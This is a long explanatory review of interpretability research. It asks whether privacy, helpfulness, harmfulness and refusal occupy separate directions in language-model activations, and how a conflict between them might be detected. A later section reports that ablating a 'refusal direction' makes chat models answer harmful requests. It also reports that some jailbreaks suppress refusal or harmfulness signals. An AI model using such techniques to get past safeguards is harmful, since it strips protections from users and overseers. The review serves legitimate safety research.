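# Whether privacy, helpfulness and other safety concepts are separate directions in a language model, and whether their conflicts can be read there

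## Concepts as directions in a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have found that simple arithmetic on activations recovers many concepts, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, or whether a remark is toxic. Safety researchers would like to do the same for privacy, harmfulness and helpfulness. If each had its own recognisable pattern in the activations, researchers might be able to detect there when a request brings two of them into conflict.

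A manager planning next week's shifts might ask an office assistant built on such a model why Dana is away. The assistant's input includes a medical note that Dana submitted to claim sick pay. A full answer would help the manager but expose Dana's diagnosis. The assistant could protect Dana by refusing to answer, but that would give the manager nothing to plan with. It could also say only that Dana is on leave until Thursday, which gives him nearly all he needs. The answer shows only the outcome. A conflict between privacy and helpfulness, if the model contains one, would have to appear earlier, in the activations. Looking for it there requires some agreement on what the terms mean.

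### What studies count as private, helpful and harmful

Work on privacy in language models relies heavily on contextual integrity, an account developed by the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, rather than as secrecy or control. A complete description of a flow specifies five parameters: the subject whom the information concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the constraint on the flow, such as "with consent". Here the subject is Dana, the sender is the assistant, the recipient is the manager, the type is a diagnosis, and the transmission principle is that Dana supplied it only for sick pay. If the recipient were instead a company doctor whom Dana had agreed to see, sharing the same diagnosis might be appropriate.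 *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) notes that changing even one element makes a different flow, so whether it is justified has to be considered again.

*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) includes a test in which the right response depends on who asks and when. The model should withhold someone's address when a fellow shopper asks for it during a chat about laptops, but share it when the delivery team asks after checkout. A model that always withholds or always shares gets one of these cases wrong. A measure of privacy inside a model therefore has to track a relation among several facts, not just detect a medical word.

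In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) give models a scene much like Dana's. At a team lunch, Kendall asks why Alex has been absent, and the model plays a colleague whom Alex has told, in confidence, about an eating disorder. They focus on information type, recipient and transmission principle because, they argue, sender and subject only name the actors. But the sender seems to matter too, since Dana could tell the manager the diagnosis in person without wronging anyone.

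Studies usually measure helpfulness on the finished response. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports each model's leakage rate and its helpfulness, which another language model scores out of 3. When researchers prompted Mistral-7B to first work out which facts a task needed, leakage fell from 47.9% to 28.8% and helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17. The same prompt on Qwen-2.5-7B cut leakage from 50.3% to 44.8% but raised helpfulness from 1.99 to 2.13. Further training of Mistral-7B brought its helpfulness back up to 1.84, with leakage at 31.1%. How far privacy and helpfulness conflict evidently depends on the model and its training.

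Harmfulness is usually a label on the request. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi et al., 2026) contrasts prompts that aim to elicit harmful output, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones. A classifier trained on such data would probably label the manager's polite question harmless, even if Dana objected to it. Harmfulness therefore applies to a request, helpfulness to a response and privacy to a flow of information, so a comparison of how a model represents them may use activations from different places in the text.

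### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, usually of a few thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the update for layer ℓ as a sum:

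h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms what is already at each position. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation here means the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. Attention in these models carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the end of the prompt can reflect all of the note, the manager's question and his reason for asking. Studies commonly read the activation there.

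A concept may lie along any direction in the residual stream, meaning any unit vector in that space. No operation singles out the stream's individual entries, so a single entry, such as entry 512, need not represent anything.

### Finding a direction and using it

Every recipe begins with activations from examples that have the concept and examples that lack it. The difference in means subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1:

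v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The principal-component method subtracts the activations within each matched pair, centres the differences on their mean, and takes the direction along which they vary most. A logistic probe fits a vector of weights w, one for each entry of the activation vector h, and a constant b, so that p = σ(w·h + b) predicts the label. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the probe's direction is w scaled to length 1. Difference in means is the simplest of these methods, and *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) cites reports that it often recovers a direction better than the principal-component method does.

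Given a direction v for a concept, researchers can read the concept from an activation h by computing the projection v·h, a single score. They can steer the model by changing the activation to h′ = h + αv as the model runs, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. They can also ablate the direction by removing the projection, which gives h′ = h − (v·h)v. All three methods assume that the concept lies along a line, which is called the linear representation hypothesis.

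Suppose activations had only two entries. Two requests where the assistant should withhold something have activations (5, 3) and (7, 5), and two where it may share have activations (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (6, 4) and (2, 1), and their difference is (4, 3). Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives the difference-in-means direction, (0.8, 0.6). Along this direction, the withholding examples score 5.8 and 8.6 and the sharing examples score 2.0 and 2.4, so any threshold between 2.4 and 5.8 separates the two groups.

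The manager's question has activation (5, 5). Its score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, well within the range of the cases for withholding. Steering with α = −5 changes the activation to (5, 5) − (4, 3) = (1, 2). This matches one of the sharing examples, so later layers would process the two identically. Ablation changes the original activation to (−0.6, 0.8), which scores zero. Barez and colleagues warn that if ablation leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, the model may still be using the information, since it can hold redundant copies.

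The other methods give different directions for the same four points. With the examples paired in order, the differences are (4, 1) and (4, 5). Centring removes their mean, which is what the two pairs have in common, and leaves (0, −2) and (0, 2). The principal component is therefore (0, 1), which happens to work here anyway. A logistic probe with no penalty on large weights approaches (0.71, 0.71), the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

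| Recipe | Direction | Withholding examples | Sharing examples | Manager's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (0.80, 0.60) | 5.8, 8.6 | 2.0, 2.4 | 7.0 |
| Principal component | (0, 1) | 3.0, 5.0 | 2.0, 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Logistic probe | (0.71, 0.71) | 5.7, 8.5 | 2.1, 2.1 | 7.1 |

Each method separates the examples perfectly, but the directions given by the difference in means and the principal component are 53° apart (a cosine of 0.6).

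### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of such a reading is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, and it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. If two withholding requests score 7 and 3 and two sharing requests score 4 and 2, the withholding request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a value below 0.5 means the score ranks examples the wrong way round.

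This calculation must use examples that played no part in finding the direction. With thousands of entries and only a few hundred examples, some boundary will nearly always divide the training set, however arbitrary the labels. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) shows this with probes for malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using agent sees. A probe with 107,520 inputs, trained on randomly shuffled labels, still scored 1.000 on its training data but 0.492 on held-out data with the real labels. Trying every layer and keeping the one with the best test score is also a kind of fitting, and can inflate that score. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, avoids this by choosing the layer within the training data and holding out whole groups of related examples. Even then, a held-out score only measures how well the direction works on similar data. Karlekar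 and colleagues point out that a direction learned from one prompt style or source often fails on another.

### Three meanings of "separable"

Papers use "separable" or "separate" for three different properties of concepts. A concept is linearly decodable if a flat boundary divides examples of it from non-examples. Two concepts are distinct in direction if their vectors point different ways. They are independently controllable if someone can change one without changing the other. An engineer who wants to make the assistant more discreet about Dana without making it less useful to the manager needs independent control, but most of the evidence is about a weaker property.

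Two concepts can both be perfectly decodable from the same direction. Suppose that both requests that call for withholding in the toy example mention an illness, and neither request that calls for sharing does. A probe for "mentions illness" will then find exactly the same direction as the probe for "ought to withhold". Only examples where one concept applies without the other could distinguish them, such as a request about a confidential salary, or about an illness that Dana has already announced to the whole team.

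Two different directions don't prove that there are two concepts either, as the table shows. The same problem can occur in real models. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examined 46 image models and looked for a direction that leads from "two" to "three". They found a consistent direction every time within one kind of picture, such as hand gestures or written digits, but it carried over detectably from one kind of picture to another in only 46.9% of cases. Language models may or may not split privacy in the same way. If they do, a privacy direction found from medical examples could differ from one found from financial examples for this reason alone.

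A concept may also be decodable but hard to control. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, fifty questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and fifty about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a logistic probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet adding the difference-in-means direction made the model refuse less and fabricate more. They also built a direction that did favour refusal, using the output weights of words such as "No" and "cannot". Its cosine with a detection direction built the same way was only 0.12. This low cosine is weak evidence, since they report that cosines were near chance level for behaviours they could steer as well as for those they could not. The failed intervention is stronger evidence, though it comes from one behaviour. *Linear Representations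 of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found something similar in Qwen3 14B, where directions that recovered a word's parent category reasonably well had only weak control over the model's word predictions.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to illustrate which claims each kind of evidence supports. If activations at a layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If replacing the activation changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention has an effect under the test conditions. This does not show that the refusal mechanism has been found, or that the effect will hold under a new kind of attack.

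Two concepts can have separate directions in one layer and still not be independently controllable, because later layers can mix them. Suppose privacy lies along (1, 0) and helpfulness along (0, 1), at right angles, and a later layer computes the answer's helpfulness as the helpfulness entry minus half the privacy entry. An activation of (2, 6) then gives 6 − 1 = 5. Steering by 4 along privacy changes the activation to (6, 6), which leaves the helpfulness entry at 6 but lowers the answer's helpfulness to 6 − 3 = 3.

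In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in two small models, using sentences from an artificial grammar with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and found that most features were sensitive to a single concept. Then they steered the feature that correlated best with each concept and used a probe at the final layer to measure what else changed. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the summed effect on the others. Its averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects together typically outweighed the intended effect. Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with one another,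 even though each affected several concepts. Steering in the main experiment was strong, at five times a feature's largest activation in the training data, and weaker steering might affect other concepts less.

The geometry of a single layer cannot show whether two concepts are separate. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that even orthogonal directions may not be independent. It proposes a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if ablating one does not change how strongly the other is expressed, including in later layers.

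## What geometry predicts about separate concepts and conflicts

Several theories describe how a model might arrange its concepts. They give some idea of when two concepts should have separate directions and what a conflict between them would look like in the activations.

### Strong and weak linearity

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature a network uses lies along a direction, and the weak form holds that some features do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong form. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as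 a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Lee and colleagues would replace both forms with narrower claims, each about one feature in one model, at one location and on one set of data. The choice of feature can decide the result. They describe a model trained on records of Othello games, in which linear probes for black against white stones were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Similarly, a model might have a clean direction for "this recipient may have this fact" and a poor one for "this fact is private". Researchers who probed only for the second would wrongly conclude that the model does not represent privacy linearly.

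### When independent concepts should be orthogonal

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a formal reason to expect separate directions. It defines a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays fixed, and specifies each concept by pairs of outputs, such as "king" and "queen" for gender or "king" and "roi" for language. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English into both French and Russian at once.

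Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on how one measures angles, and the model's predictions don't determine which measure to use. At the last layer, the probability of each possible next word depends on the dot product of the activation with that word's output vector. Two concepts that lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the space of output vectors are at right angles. If we double the first entry of every output vector and halve the first entry of every activation, all the dot products stay the same, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But the two concepts now lie along (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6 instead of 0.

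Park and colleagues therefore look for a causal inner product, a replacement for the dot product under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Their estimate is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. It assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries little information about the other. They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, and most pairs came out nearly orthogonal. Steering fitted the theory too. After prompts such as "Long live the", a push along the gender direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged.

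It is unclear how much of this applies to privacy. As Lee and colleagues point out, the proofs cover only the last layer, while most experiments find that probes and steering work best in the middle layers. The theory also requires concepts that pairs of single words can express. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, questions whether truthfulness or sycophancy can be expressed this way, and privacy seems at least as hard to express this way.

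The critique's more damaging point is that near-orthogonality is easy to obtain. After the same transformation, words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although opposites ought to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random objects gave the same pattern, and so did untrained output vectors. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, or 0.016 when n is 4,096. A cosine near zero between privacy and helpfulness is therefore roughly what one should expect by default, so it is weak evidence that the two concepts are separate. A large cosine would be more informative.

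Causal separability does help to locate the conflict in Dana's case, which is between properties of the answer. Privacy and usefulness can vary freely across requests, since the manager might ask for a fact that is confidential, useful, both or neither. But they may not vary freely across the possible answers to a single request. If the manager needs the diagnosis itself, no answer can both supply it and protect it, so one of the four combinations is missing. Extended to this case, the theory would predict orthogonal directions for the two properties of the request, but it makes no such prediction for the properties of the answer.

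### Overlap when concepts outnumber dimensions

An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks use these almost orthogonal directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which it called superposition. This would clearly be useful in language models. For example, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of more than 128,000 entries.

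Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature with strength 1 causes a false reading of 0.31 on each of its neighbours. This interference does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together.

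Suppose a model stores helpfulness along u = (1, 0) and privacy along v = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. Adding 2u to an activation raises its projection on v by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so steering towards helpfulness would also raise the privacy score. The overlap would also distort readings. A request with helpfulness 5 and no privacy at stake has activation 5u = (5, 0), which scores 5 on u and 3 on v. A monitor that reports a conflict whenever both scores exceed 2 would wrongly flag this request.

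However, overlapping concepts can still be readable separately. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector along which a model represents a feature from the vector that a probe uses to read it. To avoid interference, the privacy probe has to be orthogonal to the helpfulness representation, and it doesn't matter whether the two representations are orthogonal to each other. In the example, the probe vectors (1, −0.75) for helpfulness and (0, 1.25) for privacy meet this condition:

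| Request | Activation | Projections on u and v | Readings from the corrected probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 5, privacy 0 | (5, 0) | 5, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Helpfulness 5, privacy 5 | (8, 4) | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |

The correction amplifies random noise by a quarter because both probe vectors have length 1.25. The closer the two representations are, the longer the probe vectors have to be.

When a model stores more features than it has dimensions, no set of linear probes can remove all the interference between them. Garg and colleagues consider a model that stores m features, of which at most k are active at once. They prove that a width proportional to k² log m is enough to read all the features linearly to a fixed accuracy, and that nearly this much is necessary. In this formula, doubling the number of features active at once quadruples the width, while even squaring the number stored only doubles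 it. The manager's question activates privacy and helpfulness together, probably along with illness, work and authority. Interference may well be worse for such requests than for the simpler ones researchers use to train probes.

A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly, but every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

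Some evidence suggests that related concepts overlap heavily in real models. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, in two Llama models. Three components captured over 45% of the variance among the axes in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model, compared with about 9% if the axes had been orthogonal. When they steered a word along one axis, the model's ratings of it on other axes shifted in proportion to the cosines between the axes, as the example with u and v would suggest. The ratings were of single words, so the numbers may not transfer to requests. But protecting Dana and helping her manager are both things a good assistant does, and a shared component for "good" could make their directions overlap.

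### The cylindrical account

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that some of the unpredictability in steering doesn't come from overlap and would remain even with a better estimate of the direction. They still assume that each concept has a fixed direction, but no longer assume that independent concepts can be orthogonal. They call this an extension of the linear hypothesis, but the two hypotheses make competing predictions about steering.

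In this account, the axis of the cylinder for a single request is the difference between an activation that yields a normal answer and one that yields an answer expressing the target concept. This difference is a sum of contributions from many overlapping concepts, so the parts of those contributions perpendicular to the axis must cancel out. For example, in two dimensions, if the target concept contributes (3, 2) and all the others together contribute (1, −2), the axis is their sum, (4, 0), and the perpendicular parts, 2 and −2, cancel.

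A steering vector estimated from other requests will usually miss the axis slightly. The vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) miss it by the same angle, so they should work equally well on the simple linear account. On the cylindrical account, (4, 1) leans towards the target concept and should bring it out early, while (4, −1) leans towards its competitors and may delay or suppress it. With more dimensions, the perpendicular part can point anywhere around the axis. Gao and colleagues summarise these possibilities in a plane and call its favourable regions sensitive sectors. When concepts outnumber dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis, so knowing the axis is not enough to locate the sensitive sectors.

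They tested this with 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Shrinking the perpendicular part of a steering vector made the concept appear later and kept the output coherent for longer, as they predicted. But this also shortens the whole vector, which may explain some of both effects. They then compared pairs of requests for the same concept in Gemma. Requests with similar axes were no more alike in how much steering they needed than requests with different axes (a correlation of −0.034). The cylindrical account predicts this, but other sources of variation between requests could also produce the null result.

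*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that, across 36 datasets, steering was more reliable for behaviours whose training differences pointed in similar directions, and for those whose positive and negative examples were better separated. Both this finding and that of Gao and colleagues could hold, because this paper compared different behaviours, while Gao and colleagues compared requests within one concept. If so, geometry might indicate whether privacy is steerable on average, but not whether a given steering attempt will make the assistant more discreet about Dana.

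### Why a perfect split is cheap

Simple algebra explains why a probe can fit even shuffled labels perfectly, as the one for malicious instructions did. Suppose we have N activations with d entries each, and want a probe that gives every example whatever score we choose, such as +1 or −1. For each example x with chosen score y, the weights w and constant b must satisfy

w·x + b = y

This gives N linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If N is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (for example, no three lie on a line and no four on a plane), the equations are independent and have a solution for any choice of scores. In two dimensions, a line can split three such points in all eight possible ways. It can't always do this for four points, because no line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two.

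With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, there are 1,000 equations and 4,097 unknowns, so a plane can separate the examples under any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible two-way labellings. A labelling might mark whether privacy is at stake or whether the request has an even number of letters.

Good results on new examples are much harder to get. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scored test prompts along random directions in every layer of six models, and the AUROC stayed near 0.5. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, but 426 of them performed far worse on test data. Those probes were apparently nonlinear, though, which made overfitting even easier.

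Linear probes also seem to generalize better to new examples in wider models, at least for one concept. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) compared models of different widths on prompts that conveyed positive or negative emotion. When they projected the activations onto the two main components, the two kinds of prompt overlapped at layer 3 in every model. At the last layer, they formed distinct clusters in models with more than 3,000 dimensions and largely overlapped in narrower ones. On emotions absent from the training set, linear probes were clearly more accurate in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions than in narrower ones.

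Teo and colleagues conclude that abstract concepts need a large activation space to be linear. The ease of fitting can't explain the held-out accuracy, so the wider models do seem to differ in some way. But the experiment compared whole models from several families, and wider models generally have more parameters too, so width may not be the cause. The experiment also measured emotion rather than safety concepts, because the smaller models had no safety-trained versions to compare.

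They also derive a bound on how well linear functions can fit random labels. The bound is proportional to √(d/N), where d is the model's width and N is the number of examples. By this bound, a model four times as wide needs four times as many examples for the same protection against overfitting.

### What a conflict could look like

Suppose that both concepts can be usably read from a model. Let p and h be the strengths of the pulls towards protecting Dana and towards giving the manager a full answer. In the simplest account of the decision, the assistant answers in full with probability σ(m), where m = h − p is the margin between them. Several possible signs of a conflict follow from this account, and they don't always occur together.

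The most direct sign of a conflict is that p and h are both high. Using this sign requires probes that don't pick up each other's concept, as the overlap example showed. The probes also need comparable scales, since a 5 from one may be a stronger signal than a 5 from the other.

If the concepts compete, they should push the same margin in opposite directions, so that strengthening p makes a full answer less likely and strengthening h makes it more likely. High scores alone do not show this, and only an intervention can test it. If steering along privacy changed only the assistant's tone, the model could represent both concepts without their competing over the answer.

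Another approach is to train one probe to predict what the model should do if only privacy mattered, train another to do the same for helpfulness, and check whether their predictions differ. Disagreement scores for probes of rival moral theories are based on the same idea. The predictions could also differ because one probe is wrong, so researchers would first have to test each probe on requests where only its own value is at stake.

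Conflict might also show up as variation between sampled answers. If m is near zero, the assistant in this model gives a full answer about half the time. But two strong pulls can still produce consistent answers if one is stronger than the other, or if the assistant regularly gives a compromise such as "on leave until Thursday". Answers may also vary because both pulls are weak.

The table compares some ways of combining the two scores.

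| Case | p | h | Difference, h − p | Sum | Smaller of the two | Chance of a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opposed pulls | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| No pull either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Helpfulness only | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | over 99% |
| Conflict, helpfulness stronger | 5 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 5 | 98% |

The difference between the two scores is the same for a strong conflict as for no pull at all. A priority margin, which scores how far a response favours one value over the other, can't distinguish these cases either. The sum can't distinguish a strong conflict from a strong pull from helpfulness alone. The smaller of the two scores picks out both conflicts, but no projection onto a single direction can compute it. On this simple picture, detecting a conflict requires a two-dimensional subspace, because a conflict depends on both scores.

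A model might still have a dedicated direction for conflict, but a probe that detects conflicts would be poor evidence of it. If privacy (p) and helpfulness (h) are each 0 or 1, their sum exceeds 1.5 only when both are present, so a probe could succeed just by adding the two concepts' directions.

A linear probe for conflicts may not exist, even if each concept has its own linear probe. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that two features can each be linearly separable when their conjunction is not, even if the vectors that read them are orthogonal. For example, suppose each concept counts as present when its score is above zero. Two conflicts score (1, 1) and (8, 8), and two requests that involve only one concept score (10, −1) and (−1, 10). Both pairs average (4.5, 4.5), so any weighted sum gives them the same average and can't rank both conflicts above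 both of the other requests. A linear conflict probe would therefore misclassify at least one of the four, even though the model holds all the information needed to recognise a conflict.

### A two-by-two test

Researchers would need to vary privacy and usefulness separately to tell these possibilities apart. Park and colleagues varied gender and capitalisation separately by using the words "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen", which cover every combination of the two. Dana's case allows a similar design. In every version, the assistant sees the same medical note and the manager asks what is wrong with Dana, while two sentences of background change.

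| | "I still have to plan her duties for when she returns." | "I have already planned her duties for when she returns." |
|---|---|---|
| "Dana has shared this note only with payroll." | Privacy at stake, answer useful | Privacy at stake, answer of little use |
| "Dana has shared this note with everyone here." | Privacy not at stake, answer useful | Privacy not at stake, answer of little use |

Dana's return date would be enough to plan next week's shifts, but the manager now wants to plan her duties. He may need to know about her illness to judge what work she can safely do.

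The sentences have similar lengths and mostly the same words, but a probe could still learn "only" and "everyone" instead of privacy. Researchers would need many paraphrases, so that no single word identifies the cell. They should also use other ways to change whether the disclosure is appropriate, such as having Dana consent to it or having a company doctor ask. A direction that tracks privacy should respond to all of these changes. To match difficulty, they could ask the model simple factual questions about each version, such as who has seen the note, and keep only sets of four in which it does equally well on every version.

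The analysis begins with the average activation in each cell. The effect of privacy is the average change from the bottom row to the top, and the effect of usefulness is the average change from the right column to the left. To look for something specific to conflict, one computes the interaction:

I = μ(both) − μ(privacy only) − μ(usefulness only) + μ(neither)

Suppose the averages are (1, 1, 0) for neither, (5, 1, 0) for privacy only and (1, 5, 0) for usefulness only. If the average for conflicts is (5, 5, 0), the interaction is (0, 0, 0), because the conflict average equals the "neither" average plus the two separate effects. If it is (5, 5, 3), the interaction is (0, 0, 3), which lies along a direction in which neither concept changes the average by itself.

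In a real network the interaction will rarely be exactly zero, since the layers are nonlinear and any two changes to a prompt may affect each other. To be evidence of a conflict, it would have to be larger than the interaction between two factors that don't compete, such as the language of the request and its politeness. It should also recur in scenarios that weren't used to find it, such as one about a confidential salary. Researchers could then add the interaction direction to the activations for a request with no conflict. If the assistant began to hedge, or to offer partial answers such as a return date, the model would probably be using that direction. If nothing changed, the direction might only be a by-product of processing the two facts together.

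## Probing and ablation studies of harm, refusal and helpfulness

### The refusal direction

Much of what researchers know about safety concepts in activations comes from work on refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. They found it by subtracting each model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. Ablating this direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

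A difference in means between harmful and harmless requests doesn't establish whether the resulting direction represents harmfulness, refusal or both. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal vary together in the data. To separate them, the data would also need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

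### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined all four kinds of request in chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. The chat format for these models adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the turn. When the researchers removed these tokens, the models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that refusal forms there. They therefore read the activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt.

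At each position, they found the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests and the centre for answered harmless ones. They then checked which centre was closer to the activations for answered harmful requests, and which was closer to those for refused harmless ones.

| Request | Closer centre at the end of the request | Closer centre at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
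| Harmless, but the model refuses | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

At the end of the request, activations group by whether the request is harmful, so harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses group with other harmless ones. A few tokens later, activations group by what the model goes on to do. Wrongly refused requests tend to sound dangerous, so a simple detector of alarming words would probably have grouped them with the harmful ones.

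Zhao and colleagues raise the counterargument that activations at the end of the prompt might still track harmfulness, but with errors. The model would then answer a harmful request because it had by that point classed it as harmless. Clustering can't rule this out, so they used steering.

Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. This is weak evidence that the two concepts are separate, for the reasons given earlier and because the directions come from different tokens, where a model may arrange the same information differently. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates could not distinguish the two either.

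The reply-inversion task was meant to separate the model's judgement of harm from its tendency to refuse. The researchers append a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and instruct the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so that the model has to use a word of agreement to label a request harmful. When the request is to make a cake, the unsteered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". The researchers conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction produces refusals without changing that judgement.

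A reader of their online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing, because a real refusal would decline to answer at all. The reader thought the result might show that the refusal direction had failed to cause refusal. One author replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. In the author's view, training teaches a model to refuse by using certain words, and the direction makes the model produce words with that meaning, which may be shallower than declining. If the prompt did not ask for one of the two words, the author expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

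In the slides by Zhao and colleagues, the unsteered model answers "Certainly" when the request is to make a bomb, and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". If this answer reflected the model's judgement, the refusal direction would have made a bomb seem harmless. The direction probably just favours the word "No". If so, the cake example can't show that the model's judgement survived the steering, because a push towards "No" would give the same answer whatever the judgement was. The task does show that the two directions have different effects, since one pushes the answer on the cake towards "Certainly" and the other does not.

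Other evidence suggests that harm and refusal are separate concepts. Researchers have compared chat models with copies whose weights were edited to remove the refusal direction. Probes applied to activations at the words of the request detected harm almost equally well in both, with AUROCs that differed by no more than 0.003. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its harmfulness signal.

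Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high. *HARC* (2026), which found both directions in five model families, reports that other jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness signal instead. It also reports that different classes of attack occupy different regions of the plane the two directions span. Detecting a conflict between privacy and helpfulness would need something close to this two-dimensional reading. However, harmfulness and refusal are not rival values, since harmfulness is normally a reason to refuse.

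### How many directions refusal has

Models also decline to answer for reasons other than safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, assembled eleven sets of prompts. Some ask for hate speech or help with a crime. Others ask for something the model can't do, treat the model as human, or leave out information needed for an answer. One set contains harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For each set, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 of its prompts and 32 benign ones, in versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

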